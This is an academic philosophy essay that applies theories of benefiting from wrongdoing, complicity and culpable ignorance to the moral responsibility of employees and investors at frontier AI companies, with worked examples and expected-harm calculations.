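Lindstad (2019), in *What is the Wrong in Retaining Benefits from Wrongdoing?*, doubts that condemning a wrong gives beneficiaries any special duty. In his example, a man deliberately runs over the leading candidate for a job so that his friend Peter, who knows nothing of the plan, will get it. Six months later the man tells Peter what he did, then dies leaving nothing of value. If regretting the attack commits people to helping its victim, it commits everyone who regrets it and can afford to help, whether or not they gained from it as Peter did.

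Another part of Butt's argument does apply to Peter in particular. Anyone who condemns the attack wishes it had never happened, and without it Peter would not have the job. Lindstad replies that giving up a gain can't change the past. He adds that much else depends on past wrongs, probably including the existence of his own article, but condemning those wrongs gives readers no reason to wish the article away. He doesn't claim to have refuted the principle, and he is inclined to share the intuition that Peter owes something, but he thinks nobody has yet explained why.

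Knight (2013), in *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck*, offers an explanation that doesn't rely on the principle. Luck egalitarians hold that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others because of risks they did not choose to take. On this view, B should help C on the island simply because B was lucky and C was unlucky. To distinguish the two views, Knight adds Bystander, who is as well off as the beneficiary but because of natural talent, and Unfortunate, who is as badly off as the victim but because she was born with little talent.

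In Knight's example, the victim and Unfortunate each have $10,000 a year, and the beneficiary gains $10,000 a year from the wrong. Under the beneficiary pays principle, the victim receives the whole gain and ends up with $20,000, while Unfortunate stays at $10,000. Knight would rather give them $15,000 each, and he sees no reason to excuse Bystander from sharing the cost. On his view, someone who inherited $44 million would owe the badly off at least as much as an Anthropic employee with the same amount in stock. The heir might owe more, because joining a young company for its shares is partly a chosen gamble.

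Butt's limit on what beneficiaries owe suggests a reply. Giving up $10,000 returns the beneficiary to where she would have been if nobody had done wrong, but giving up $5,000 leaves Bystander poorer than she would have been. A luck egalitarian will answer that Bystander never deserved her talent, so she can't complain about losing part of what it brought her. The two sides therefore disagree about whether people are entitled to what they had before the wrong, which is a more basic question than what they owe when they benefit from one.

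Duus-Otterström (2017), in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem*, defends the idea that it matters when one person's gain and another's loss come from the same wrong. Passing the gain to the victim may be necessary to defeat the wrongdoer's plan. This reasoning fits Peter's case well, because the driver attacked the other candidate to get Peter the job. It is less convincing for AI, because a company that grants shares to its office manager wants her to profit but presumably doesn't endanger the public for her sake.

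Other critics go further than Knight and Lindstad. Huseby (2015), in *Should the beneficiaries pay?*, argues that philosophers should reject the principle, both for climate change and in general. Martin Sandbu denies that benefit makes investors responsible.

Butt, in *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable* (2014), tries to win over such sceptics with a case designed to favour the principle. In it, Butt writes to a topiarist before going on holiday, offering £1,000 to cut his hedge into a peacock, but forgets to post the letter. Meanwhile his neighbour leaves the same topiarist £1,000 for a peacock of her own, and an enemy redirects the work to Butt's hedge. Butt comes home and is delighted. When somebody knocks, he assumes it is the topiarist and opens the door holding an envelope of cash. It is the neighbour, who explains what happened and asks for the envelope.

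Some audiences find it obvious that the beneficiary should hand over the money, but others firmly deny that he has any such duty. Butt stresses that although the beneficiary didn't choose to receive the peacock, he does choose whether to keep the money. For people who still see no duty, Butt makes a weaker claim, using Jeffrie Murphy's example of a man beside a swimming pool who won't put down his drink to save a drowning child. Even someone who thinks the man violates nobody's rights can blame him, and might also be able to blame a beneficiary who sends the neighbour away.

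Matthew Lindauer and Christian Barry have studied such judgments experimentally. As Lindstad notes, their results suggest that people quite commonly believe innocent beneficiaries have a stronger duty to help than other innocent people. So the intuition isn't limited to philosophers who already accept the principle. But it may still come from something other than the gain, such as the ordinary belief that people should give back what belongs to someone else.

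### When keeping a gain prolongs the harm

In *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* (2016), Barry and Wiens deny that a gain is ever enough by itself to create a duty to the victim. In one of their cases, two strangers meet in a café where one of them has taken shelter after a terrorist bombing, and they later make a fortune together. They owe the wounded no more than other rich people do. But if Bill steals John's car, gives it to Susan and disappears, Susan must return it, although she is as innocent as the business partners. The difference, according to Barry and Wiens, is that John remains without his car because Susan keeps it. They conclude that innocent beneficiaries owe the victim repair if and only if their taking and keeping the gain sustains a wrongful harm.

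A beneficiary can keep a harm going by holding something to which the victim has a claim, or its value in another form. If Bill keeps John's car and gives Susan his own old car, which he no longer needs, she may owe John up to the value of the car John lost. A person can also keep a harm going by profiting from an institution that violates other people's claims on it. At a law firm whose practices hold women back, perhaps no particular woman had a right to a particular promotion. The men who were promoted still have a duty to the women, even if some of them would have been promoted under fair rules.

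The duty ends when someone settles the victim's claim. If Bill sells the stolen car, gives Susan the money and later compensates John in full, Susan may keep the money. If a court makes the law firm compensate the women and reform its practices, the promoted men still benefited from the discrimination but no longer owe its victims anything for having benefited.

Lindstad accepts this reasoning for stolen goods but thinks it applies to little else. In another of Barry and Wiens's cases, a thief takes Wanda's car, she misses a job interview, and Brent, the only other candidate, gets the job. If Brent can persuade the firm to interview them both again, refusing to try keeps Wanda from a fair chance. If the firm has stopped hiring, his resignation would not help her. He could send her money, but so could anyone else with money to spare.

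This objection is strong in the case of most employees of AI companies. If the office manager gave back all her shares, her company would go on training models as before and the public would be in the same danger. A founder who could stop a project is more like Susan with the car, since he could help the people at risk by giving up something he has. But that something is his power over the company, which he would have even if his shares were worthless.

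Barry and Wiens are stricter about gains that a person can still refuse. They imagine a man at the law firm who learns about the discrimination just as he hears of his promotion. They think he must turn it down even if refusing damages his career, and even if he is sure that another man will get the job by the same unfair process. If he accepts, he owes the women greater sacrifices than he otherwise would.

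Being replaceable therefore doesn't excuse him. Employees at AI companies face a similar choice repeatedly, because their stock vests over time. An employee who knew little about the company's conduct when she joined may know a good deal by the time her next shares vest.

### Receiving a benefit and accepting it

If the man at the law firm takes the promotion, he becomes an active beneficiary, someone who seeks, accepts or keeps a gain he could have declined. A. John Simmons distinguished receiving a benefit from accepting one in the debate about whether people must obey the state because they benefit from it. On his account, people accept a benefit only if they try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly. For example, everyone on a street receives some protection from a police patrol and could avoid it only by moving, while a shared well benefits only those who choose to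 draw water from it.

Avia Pasternak argues that people have a duty not to benefit voluntarily from wrongdoing, and that those who break it owe more than involuntary beneficiaries do. This seems right. Butt's limit protects involuntary beneficiaries because it would be unfair to make someone worse off for receiving a benefit she never asked for. A voluntary beneficiary could have refused the benefit, so she has less reason to complain if accepting it leaves her worse off.

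Robert Goodin and Pasternak argue that people who could not have avoided benefiting from a wrong may still not be innocent if they intended to benefit from it and acted on that intention. The pensioner who owned part of the chemical plant might have been unable to leave her fund. But if she learned that the owner was saving money on the tank, took out a larger mortgage because she expected higher dividends, and hoped the inspectors would stay away, she would have made his gamble part of her own plans.

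A good intention might also reduce what a person owes. Unterreiner's *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* discusses people who oppose an injustice from which they benefit, and suggests that the duty to give up a gain may depend on a person's intent in acquiring and using it. That would favour an employee who takes a job at an AI company to make it safer and gives most of her stock to people working on the same problem. It would do less for a colleague who means to be generous one day, and people can easily misjudge their own motives when millions of dollars depend on them.

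By these standards a salary is an active benefit, since people apply for jobs and agree on their pay. But the benefit may be smaller than the salary itself. If an assistant earns $165,000 at an AI company and could have earned $120,000 at a bank, the company has made her only $45,000 a year better off. Barry and Kirby, in *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, doubt that this is the only way to measure a benefit. They discuss white-owned businesses in South Africa which argued that they would have made more money without apartheid. Even if so, it seems right that they should help its victims out of the profits they did make. On that measure, the assistant's whole salary counts. But she worked for it, as A worked for her harvest on Butt's island, which is a reason to count only the $45,000.

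Vested equity is also an active benefit, but luck may account for most of its value. If an employee received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 and now has $66 million of it, she accepted the award willingly but had no assurance that it would grow so much. Most of her wealth therefore came to her roughly as B's extra crop came to B. She still isn't a passive beneficiary now, because once she is free to sell the stock, she can give the money away. If she sold it and kept the cash, she would still have the gain. Unvested stock is harder to decline, since the usual way to do so is to resign.

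A pension holding is normally a passive benefit, since its owner seldom picks the companies. A saver who objected to AI companies might have to research other funds and pay higher fees to avoid a gain of a few dollars. But if she knows that her scheme offers a similar fund without those companies for the same fees, she could decline the gain by sending an email, so keeping it would be a choice, although a very small one.

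### Gains that come before the harm

Most of these theories start with a past wrong, a victim it harmed and somebody who holds the gain, but with AI the gains have mostly come before the harm.

The theories work best for harm that has already happened. Suppose a company releases a model without a safeguard it knows is necessary, fraudsters use the model to steal from people, and the careless release adds $100 million to the company's value. If staff held about 15 percent of the company, as they did at Anthropic's listing, their share of the gain would be about $15 million, or some $2,900 for each of 5,300 employees. Under Butt's limit, an average employee who benefited passively could owe the victims no more than that, even if she held $44 million of stock. If the company compensated the victims in full, she would owe them nothing, and the payment would have come partly out of the value of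 her shares.

The employee may have gained much more from the wrong if it was larger than one careless release. Barry and Kirby explain that Butt measures a gain by comparing the actual world with one in which everyone dealt with each other justly and by consent. If the company only needed to add the safeguard, the employee would be nearly as rich in that world as she is now. If it should not have trained frontier models without public permission, her shares might be almost worthless there, and nearly all of her wealth would count as a gain from the wrong.

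When a company takes a wrongful risk and nothing happens, no one has a loss to be compensated for. Butt uses "victims of injustice" for people whom someone has both wronged and harmed, so his argument gives the public no claim to compensation. Barry and Wiens come closer to supporting such a claim, because they count the violation of a right as a wrongful harm even if it leaves a person no worse off. If people have a right against such risks, the company violates it for as long as the danger lasts. But the office manager doesn't prolong the danger by keeping her shares, and once the danger has passed, the violation has ended, so she can't be sustaining it.

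Still, it may seem wrong to keep money that came from such a risk. Suppose the housemate had played Russian roulette to win a $1,000 bet and given half her winnings to her brother, who knew nothing about it. Most people would probably say she should not keep her half, but they might disagree about her brother's. The sleeping woman lost nothing, so it is also unclear who should receive the money.

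Goodin's view fits this case better. He thinks wrongdoing taints a person's title to the gains from it, and Duus-Otterström describes the resulting duty as a duty to return the gains to society's general pool of resources. Employees of a reckless AI company could then owe their gains to the public even if no disaster came. Lindstad finds the idea of taint mysterious. If the taint stays attached to the money, giving the money away only passes the taint on, and if it means that the owner's title is weak, we still need to know what weakened it.

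Future harm may be impossible to repair, as extinction would be. In that case, money can help only beforehand, by paying for work that makes the disaster less likely. Butt's reasoning partly carries over, because somebody who condemns a gamble has at least as much reason to prevent the harm as to repair it. But Lindstad's objection carries over too. The heir to a shipping fortune can pay for safety research as easily as an AI employee can, and if both condemn the gamble, both are committed to helping.

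Lesser disasters would leave victims, but by then the beneficiaries may have spent the money. Barry and Wiens allow that people who innocently build their lives around a gain may owe less than they received, or even nothing. In their version of the driveway case, a forged note convinces you that the new surface is a gift from a friend, so you take a holiday with the $2,000 you had saved for the driveway. They think you still owe your neighbour something, though perhaps only what the holiday would have been worth to you if you had also paid for the driveway.

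An employee who sold her shares in 2027 and bought a house might make the same defence if one of the company's models shut down a hospital network in 2030. But Barry and Wiens deny this defence to anyone who even suspected something wrong with the source of their gain. If her company's own prospectus had warned of such dangers, she would find it hard to say she had suspected nothing.

Future gains can also affect whether the harm happens. B had no idea that D was moving the river, so her extra crop gave her no reason to want D to succeed. An employee with unvested stock, by contrast, knows that she may grow richer if her company releases models faster, and she knows it years before anyone can tell whether there will be victims. The company offers stock to attract and keep employees. If enough people refused it, the company would have to pay them another way or employ fewer of them, but if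 she alone refuses, it will probably hire someone else.

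## How one person is tied to what a company does

An office manager at a frontier AI company helps it run, but the company would almost certainly go on training models if she resigned. Philosophers who study complicity, which is responsibility for a wrong that other people mainly do, disagree about which of these facts matters. On the causal account, she is complicit in the company's wrongs only if she contributes to them, while on the participatory account, intentionally joining in is enough, even if it makes no difference.

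### Contributing to a wrong

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and causality*, argues that nobody can take part in another person's wrong without causally contributing to it. A murderer and the friend who lent him the gun both help to cause the death, but Gardner distinguishes them because the friend contributes only through what the murderer does. Likewise, an engineer who certifies a corroding tank at a chemical plant helps the owner to keep using it, although the owner makes that decision.

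Acting through someone else need not reduce the blame. In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) imagines a man who wants an enemy dead and asks a friend to kill him, believing there is a 60 percent chance the friend will do it. In another version, the man builds a killing machine that works 60 percent of the time. Bazargan-Forward thinks that if the enemy dies, the man is liable on the same basis in both versions. He concludes that ordinary ideas about causing harm already cover most of what lawyers call complicity.

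Lepora and Goodin (2013) give the most detailed version of the causal account in *On Complicity and Compromise*. They hold that a person is complicit if she voluntarily does something that contributes, or could have contributed, to another's wrong, and she knew or should have known this. She need not share the wrongdoer's purpose or act jointly with him. A back-up assassin is complicit even if the first assassin hits the target, because her shot would have mattered if his gun had jammed. They judge acts by what people could reasonably expect at the time, so their account also covers risks that have not yet led to harm.

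Lepora and Goodin treat people who carry out a wrong themselves as co-principals, not accomplices. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of their book, applies this distinction to software. Consultants who adapt a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals. A researcher who improves a face-recognition algorithm only contributes to what others later do with it and may not be to blame. By the same reasoning, managers who release a model they know to be unsafe are co-principals, while a researcher whose method made the model cheaper to train is a contributor.

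### How Lepora and Goodin grade complicity

Slightly shortened, the formula that Lepora and Goodin print is:

*Pro tanto blameworthiness = function of (badness of principal wrongdoing, responsibility for contributory act, extent of contribution, shared purpose)*

"Pro tanto" means that the result can still change once people consider whether the act was justified. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* also gives a version that shows how the four factors combine:

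*Blameworthiness = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)*

**Badness** measures how bad the wrong is, not how much the main wrongdoer is to blame for it. Suppose Jim shoots a woman because Sam threatened to kill Jim's wife if he didn't. Jim has done the worse thing, but Lepora and Goodin hold that Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. So an engineer who helps with a reckless release can't reduce her own blame by pointing out that her manager was under pressure.

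**Responsibility** depends on whether the person acted voluntarily and whether she knew, or should have known, that she was contributing and that the main act was wrong. If any of these three conditions is entirely missing, her blame is zero, because both halves of the formula are multiplied by responsibility. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is therefore complicit but blameless. An employee who fears dismissal is under much less pressure, so her responsibility may be lower but is unlikely to be zero.

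**Contribution** combines six further factors. The most important is centrality, which depends on how large the contribution is and how likely it is to be necessary. If a company could finish an unsafe model in ten equally likely ways, and two of them require a particular engineer, she is necessary in 20 percent of the ways the wrong could happen. Proximity depends on how many chances and choices come between the act and the wrong, so the person who approves a release is closer to it than someone who cleaned the training data a year earlier. But an early act can weigh heavily if it is irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, which the company can't get back.

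The fourth factor, temporality, is the timing of an act relative to the wrong. An act that comes after one wrong can still contribute to the next, as when a board excuses a careless release and so makes another more likely. In *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, Lawford-Smith also uses this factor to distinguish single acts from repeated ones. The fifth factor is a person's role in planning. Lepora and Goodin compare two complicit scientists, one who helps to plan a nuclear bomb and one who does a technical job on it purely for pay. The last factor is responsiveness. People who adjust to each other's work to make the plan succeed are more responsive than those who do only what the plan requires.

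**Shared purpose** is also a matter of degree. Someone who welcomes the wrong is worse than someone who goes along with it reluctantly, although disapproval alone excuses nobody. Because the formula adds shared purpose separately, a person who wants the wrong to happen may be seriously to blame even if she contributes little. Few people at AI companies want a disaster, so this term is close to zero for most of them. Their blame then depends on the first half of the formula, where a small contribution adds little blame unless the wrong is very bad.

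Lawford-Smith says that Lepora and Goodin suggest scoring contribution from 0 to 100 as a weighted average of its six factors. The score is less precise than it looks, because the weights are a matter of judgment. Lawford-Smith applies the factors to people who buy clothes made in sweatshops. She finds that one purchase is seldom central and the buyer plans nothing, but that purchases are sometimes proximate, usually irreversible and very often repeated, so she expects shoppers to score high. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, draws on the same book but thinks that one purchase from a large retailer contributes almost nothing. An office manager who has worked at an AI company for five years could score high for repetition and very low for centrality.

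### Joining in

In *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) doesn't require a causal contribution for accountability. His main example is the Second World War bombing of Dresden, which involved hundreds of aircraft. If one crew had stayed home, the firestorm would probably have been just as bad. Kutz holds that each airman was still accountable for it, "independently of the actual difference" he made, because he intentionally took part.

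On Kutz's account, people act together if they have roughly the same goal in mind and each does something meant to further it. They don't have to want the goal for its own sake. For Kutz, an airman who opposed a raid but flew because he feared a dishonourable discharge would still have taken part in it.

Bazargan-Forward describes a case that seems to favour Kutz. A villain asks criminals for money to hire an assassin, and hundreds send small donations that total far more than she needs. No single donation makes a difference, and one donor's money might never be spent, but he still seems liable for the murder. A defender of the causal account could say that each donation belonged to some group that was just large enough to pay the assassin. This works if the money went into a common pool, but it is less convincing if the villain never spent this donor's money.

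Bazargan-Forward explains the donor's liability differently. The villain has in effect promised to use the money for a killing, and by donating on those terms, the donor makes her his agent. He is then liable for what she foreseeably does to carry out the promise, and he is liable for more if the agreement is firm and the stakes are high. This reasoning may implicate an investor who gives a company money to train its next model, since the company spends the money partly on his behalf. It applies less well to an employee, because she acts on the company's behalf rather than the company acting on hers.

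Lawford-Smith objects that Kutz makes people answer for too much. In her example, Manu knows that some workmates want to play rugby in a park, so he clears a space for them by shouting at picnickers, kicking their plates and spitting in their salad. Manu has contributed to the game, but she reads Kutz as also making the players accountable for how he behaved, which seems wrong if they knew nothing about it. The equivalent at an AI company would be making a payroll clerk answer for a tester's decision to hide failed results before a launch.

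Collins and de Haan, in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, offer a way to limit this. They argue that a member of a group shares more of the blame for what other members do if the members share intentions, influence one another and have common knowledge of what is going on. The tester's closest colleagues may meet all these conditions to a high degree, while the clerk shares only a general wish for the company to do well.

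### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic moral theologians faced the same problem centuries earlier. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the claim that a servant commits no mortal sin by bringing the ladder his master needs to climb through a window and rape a woman, if the servant does so to avoid a serious loss. In the next century Alphonsus Liguori helped establish a distinction between formal and material cooperation, which Catholic hospitals still use to decide what their staff may do.

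A person who helps a wrongdoer and shares the wrongdoer's intention cooperates formally, which on this view is always wrong. If she helps without sharing the intention, her cooperation is material. Material cooperation can be permissible if what she does is not wrong in itself and she has a good enough reason. She needs a stronger reason if the wrong is grave, if her help is closely connected to it, or if the wrongdoer couldn't easily do it without her.

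Someone at an AI company can cooperate formally in wrongdoing without intending a catastrophe. The owner of the chemical plant didn't intend a spill, but he did intend to keep using an unsafe tank, and so did the engineer who signed the form. Likewise, a manager who wants to release a model without the tests it needs shares the intention that makes the release wrong, however sincerely she hopes that no harm will result.

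A payroll clerk at the company cooperates materially and from a distance, and the need to earn a living may justify that. It probably doesn't justify an engineer's removing the tests because her manager told her to. Even if she hates the order, she is carrying out the wrong herself, and theologians treat that kind of help almost as strictly as formal cooperation.

### Risks that nobody intends

On Kutz's account, the staff of an AI company clearly act together. They share the aim of building and selling a model, and each does a job meant to further it. But they don't share an aim of harming anyone, so it is unclear whether taking part in the project makes them complicit in its unintended risks.

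Kutz introduces the problem with the example of a bank robbery. The driver knows he is taking part in a robbery but not that the target is a bank, and the gun dealer failed to check his customer's police record. When a guard is killed, it isn't obvious whether "they killed a guard" includes the driver, let alone the dealer. The driver had at least joined in a crime, whereas AI staff have joined a lawful business.

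Katz thinks employees can be responsible for more than they intend. He applies Kutz's account to an imaginary retailer, Big Box, that buys dresses from factories using child slaves. Its employees share the aim of selling goods at a profit, and Katz says each would bear some responsibility for the foreseeable wrongs that result, including the slavery. Bazargan-Forward leaves open whether his own account makes people complicit in wrongs they could foresee but didn't intend.

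Employees can be complicit only if their company is doing something wrong, and foreseeing that it will cause harm is not enough. Everyone who works for a railway can foresee that its trains will kill some people, but a ticket clerk is not complicit in those deaths if the railway is worth having and takes proper care. When a company is doing something wrong, it also matters whether the wrong is part of the project its staff have joined.

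The bookkeeper at the chemical plant took part in making chemicals but not in the owner's gamble on a faulty tank, because the owner could have made the same chemicals with a sound one. The same may be true at an AI company whose only wrong is to leave out a safeguard. An engineer who had no part in that decision could share the aim of building the model without joining in the wrong.

But if Häggström is right that nobody can yet build more powerful systems with a meaningful guarantee of safety, then building one necessarily means taking the gamble, and anyone who helps takes part in the wrong. She doesn't have to intend the disaster, just as the housemate who played Russian roulette did wrong by deliberately pulling the trigger, whether or not she intended a death.

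Some staff may join a company to make its models safer. If their tests are a step towards the release, they still contribute to it, despite their good motives. Lepora and Goodin say the same of an aid agency that supplies a warlord because local people would otherwise starve. The agency may be right to do it, but *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* quotes them as saying they would rather call this a justified contribution to a wrong than pretend that pure intentions make it no wrong at all.

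Kutz's account supports the view that staff are complicit in unintended risks if those risks are a foreseeable part of what they are jointly doing and are wrong to take. That could include the office manager as well as the research lead, but it doesn't make them equally to blame. Judging how much blame each deserves still requires knowing how much each contributes.

### "It would happen anyway"

Employees and investors may reply that the company would do the same without them. Jonathan Glover examined this defence in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". People use it in two kinds of case. A scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons may say that someone else would take it if he didn't. Or a person may say that his contribution is too small to matter.

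Glover's best-known example concerns contributions that seem too small to matter. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. Each bandit takes one bowl, and the villagers go hungry. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can feel the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say he harmed no one, although the villagers are just as hungry. Glover rejects this excuse and says that each bandit does a hundredth of the total harm.

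Derek Parfit discussed the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his version, a thousand torturers each press a button that adds an imperceptible amount of pain to each of a thousand victims, who end up in agony. He concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

But Parfit denies that each person is always responsible for an equal share of the total. If four people standing on a platform are enough to raise a hundred trapped miners to safety, a fifth who joins them adds nothing. Her equal share of the rescue would be 20 lives, but she should save ten people somewhere else instead. His principle about sets of acts therefore fits the engineers who build a model together better than it fits the applicants waiting for their jobs, who haven't done anything yet.

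Shelly Kagan gives a different reply, based on expected value. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he sells 25. Only one purchase in every 25 triggers an order. A customer who doesn't know where she falls in the sequence has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, or one expected death. So each customer should reason as if her purchase killed one chicken.

Lawford-Smith agrees with Julia Nefsky's criticism that such purchases are not always wrong on these grounds. Whether a purchase is wrong in this way depends on how likely it is to be the trigger and how bad the result would be.

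Mark Budolfson adds that one purchase may be far less likely to change production than Kagan's method suggests. In an example Katz reports, a factory makes 20,000 shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If it ever sold 18,000, it would make 25,000 the next month. Sales have never come near 18,000, so the chance that one more purchase will trigger the increase is much less than 1 in 18,000. The unsold shirts act as a buffer between purchases and production.

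AI companies have buffers too. A manager who expects some people to fall ill or resign may leave enough slack in the schedule that a model comes out on the same day with or without a particular engineer. Still, a few thousand specialists are less interchangeable than millions of shoppers, and one of them may solve a problem that has held up everyone else. The chance that one person makes a difference therefore depends on facts about how companies hire and replace people and, for investors, on whether buying or selling shares affects what a company can spend.

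Katz accepts that a purchase may make no difference, but he denies that this rules out complicity. He imagines ten thousand strangers who each throw a rock at a man. The rocks all hit him at once and kill him, though ten would have been enough. No single rock was necessary, but it would be odd to say that none of the throwers caused his death. Similarly, if a motion needs three votes and gets four, each voter belongs to a group of three whose votes would have been just enough to pass it. By this reasoning, a woman who buys one of the million dresses a company sells contributes to what the company does, even if it would sell the dresses without her.

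If people weren't complicit when their own contribution made little difference, the results would be strange. A shopper who refused on principle to buy a slave-made dress from a small trader could buy the same dress from a large retailer with a clear conscience. An engineer worried about AI could likewise avoid complicity by joining the company with the most engineers, where her work would make the least difference.

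But Carla's contribution is so small that it may not make her purchase wrong overall. Katz thinks the answer depends on what she would give up by refusing. If an equally good dress made by well-treated workers costs the same, she should buy that one. If it costs three times as much and she is buying it for her daughter on a tight budget, she may buy the cheaper one. He is less sure about a richer Carla who would lose only a little enjoyment by paying more. Even a tiny contribution may then matter, because continuing to buy can conflict with her own values or show disregard for the slaves. He considers this disregard closer to an offence than a clear wrong.

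The same weighing could produce an odd result for AI staff. An employee whose stock has mostly not vested would give up far more by resigning than Carla would by buying another dress. If this loss excused her, a company could make its staff less blameworthy just by paying them more. It makes more sense to ask how much she would have left if she resigned. If she already has several million dollars, she is more like the richer Carla than the mother on a tight budget, and she probably contributes much more than either of them.

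The defence is an even weaker claim about causation when somebody else is ready to take the job. An assassin who shoots a man kills him, even if another assassin was waiting to do it. A ready replacement affects how much worse his act made the world, not whether he did it. On Kutz's account the replacement matters even less, because only the employee has joined in.

### What one engineer adds

Suppose one engineer's work raises the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people by one in ten million. That amounts to 800 expected deaths, although her work will almost certainly make no difference to whether everyone dies.

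Parfit argues against ignoring small chances when the stakes are very high. If nuclear engineers ignored every one-in-a-million daily chance that a component would cause a catastrophe, then with many components in many reactors, a catastrophe would soon follow. Similarly, if 10,000 AI engineers each add a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe, together they add a one-in-a-thousand chance, or 8 million expected deaths.

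Nobody can measure one engineer's effect on the risk, but dividing a company's assumed effect among its staff gives a rough check. If a company the size of Anthropic accounted for 8 million expected deaths, that would be about 1,500 for each of its 5,300 staff. If it raised the risk by only one in a million, the average would be 1.5 expected deaths per person. These averages assign everyone an equal share, which Parfit warns against, and some people contribute far more than others.

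The figure of 800 is also based on the assumption that nobody else would have done her work if she had refused. The table shows how the answer changes without that assumption.

| What the engineer's work does | What would happen if she refused the job | Difference she makes |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the chance by one in ten million | Nobody would take the job | 800 more expected deaths |
| Raises it by one in ten million | 80 percent chance that an equal would take it, otherwise nobody | 160 more |
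| Raises it by one in ten million | An equal would certainly take it | None |
| Raises it by one in ten million | A less careful person would take it and raise the chance by 1.5 in ten million | 400 fewer |
| Lowers it by one in ten million | Nobody would take the job | 800 fewer |
| Lowers it by one in ten million | An equal would certainly take it | None |

An engineer who says she is replaceable has to consider the whole chain of replacements. If the person who would have taken her job does the same work at a rival company instead, her taking the job may still have added an engineer to the industry. But if she would otherwise have gone to that rival herself, turning down this job might not have reduced the risk.

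Being replaceable reduces a person's credit as well as their blame. If an equally good applicant would have done a safety researcher's work, she has not lowered the risk by taking the job, whatever her work achieves. Unless safety researchers are harder to replace, she can't claim to have prevented 800 expected deaths while a colleague who makes models more capable claims to make no difference.

An engineer often won't know whether her work raises or lowers the risk. A tool for understanding how models reason might help detect a dangerous model, but it might also help the company build one sooner. If there is a 60 percent chance that the tool raises the risk by one in ten million and a 40 percent chance that it lowers it by as much, the expected effect is an increase of 0.2 in ten million, or 160 deaths. A small change in her estimate of the odds would turn that increase into a decrease,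 and she may have a financial reason to prefer the estimate that shows a decrease.

Counting the benefits can change the result just as easily. If advanced AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, an engineer whose work made it arrive 70 minutes earlier would save about 800 people. By expected value alone, those lives would cancel the harm, though a contractualist would not let her offset the harm with the benefit.

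The engineer may still be to blame even if taking the job makes no difference to the risk. If her company is taking a wrongful gamble and she knowingly helps, she is complicit on Kutz's account, and on Lepora and Goodin's too, since her work contributes to the gamble even if someone else would have done it. But refusing would have made nobody safer, which weakens the case that she should have refused. If her work lowers the risk, she may be right to take the job even though it helps the company. An engineer whose work raises the risk and who would be hard to replace has neither defence.

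## What employees and investors knew or should have known

An engineer who knowingly helps with a wrongful gamble is complicit in it, but colleagues who do the same work may disagree about the risk. One may think the models could kill everyone, another may have read the arguments for that and found them absurd, and a third may avoid the subject. To judge them, we need to know which states of mind make a person culpable, and when people are to blame for what they don't know.

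### Four levels of awareness

Criminal lawyers have the most precise vocabulary for this. The Model Penal Code distinguishes four levels of awareness. The American Law Institute published it in 1962 as a template statute, and many American states have partly copied it. The table applies the four levels to the owner of the chemical plant with the corroding tank.

| Level | What the code requires | What it would mean for the owner |
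|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the harm is his "conscious object" | He wants the tank to split so that he can claim on the insurance |
| Knowledge | He is aware that the harm is "practically certain" | He knows it will split this winter and leaves it |
| Recklessness | He "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" | He knows it may split and puts off replacing it |
| Negligence | He "should be aware" of such a risk but isn't | He has never thought to have it inspected |

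For recklessness and negligence, his conduct must also be a "gross deviation" from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would do in his situation.

Hardly anyone at an AI company intends to harm people. Many know of lesser harms, such as fraud by users, but like a railway ticket clerk who foresees deaths on the line, they are to blame only if their company is doing something wrong.

Recklessness fits the fear of catastrophe best, as long as a "substantial" risk doesn't have to be a likely one. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone is surely substantial, even though the same chance of breaking a window is not. On the usual reading of the code, a reckless person has to be aware of the risk, but the court decides whether the risk was justified. So an employee who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent and thinks the risk justified escapes blame only if he is right, or at least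 has good grounds for thinking so.

The code treats pleas of necessity similarly. Someone may break the law if he believes he has to in order to prevent an evil, but that evil must actually be the greater one. An employee who says that a less careful rival would build the same model is making this kind of plea, so he has to show both that he sincerely believes his work is necessary and that it prevents the greater evil.

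Philosophers disagree most about negligence. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that it is not culpable at all, because someone who never notices a risk has not chosen to impose it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought people could be culpable for failing to notice a risk if they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to notice it. By Hart's standard, AI engineers have less excuse than most people for overlooking the risks, because they understand the technology and work among people who discuss its dangers.

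The law's comparison with a normal person works less well for moral blame. If every frontier company skips the same test, an engineer who skips it too may be doing just what his peers do. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, Judge Learned Hand held that an entire industry can fall below a reasonable standard. We should likewise be able to criticize an entire industry on moral grounds.

### Ignorance that is a person's own fault

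In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know the danger because he hasn't kept up with his medical journal. Smith calls the failure to read a "benighting act" and the treatment an "unwitting wrongful act". The doctor is doing what he thinks best when he treats the baby, so if he is to blame, we have to trace the blame back to his earlier failure to read the journal.

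Tracing blame for ignorance back to an earlier failure to learn works well for a manager who approves a model without opening the test report. It works less well for an office manager, because it is hard to say when she should have learned about AI safety. Tracing also raises a problem of luck. Two doctors may neglect the same journal, but only one of them later treats a premature baby and, not knowing what the journal reported, blinds it. If all the blame comes from the neglect, the two doctors seem equally culpable.

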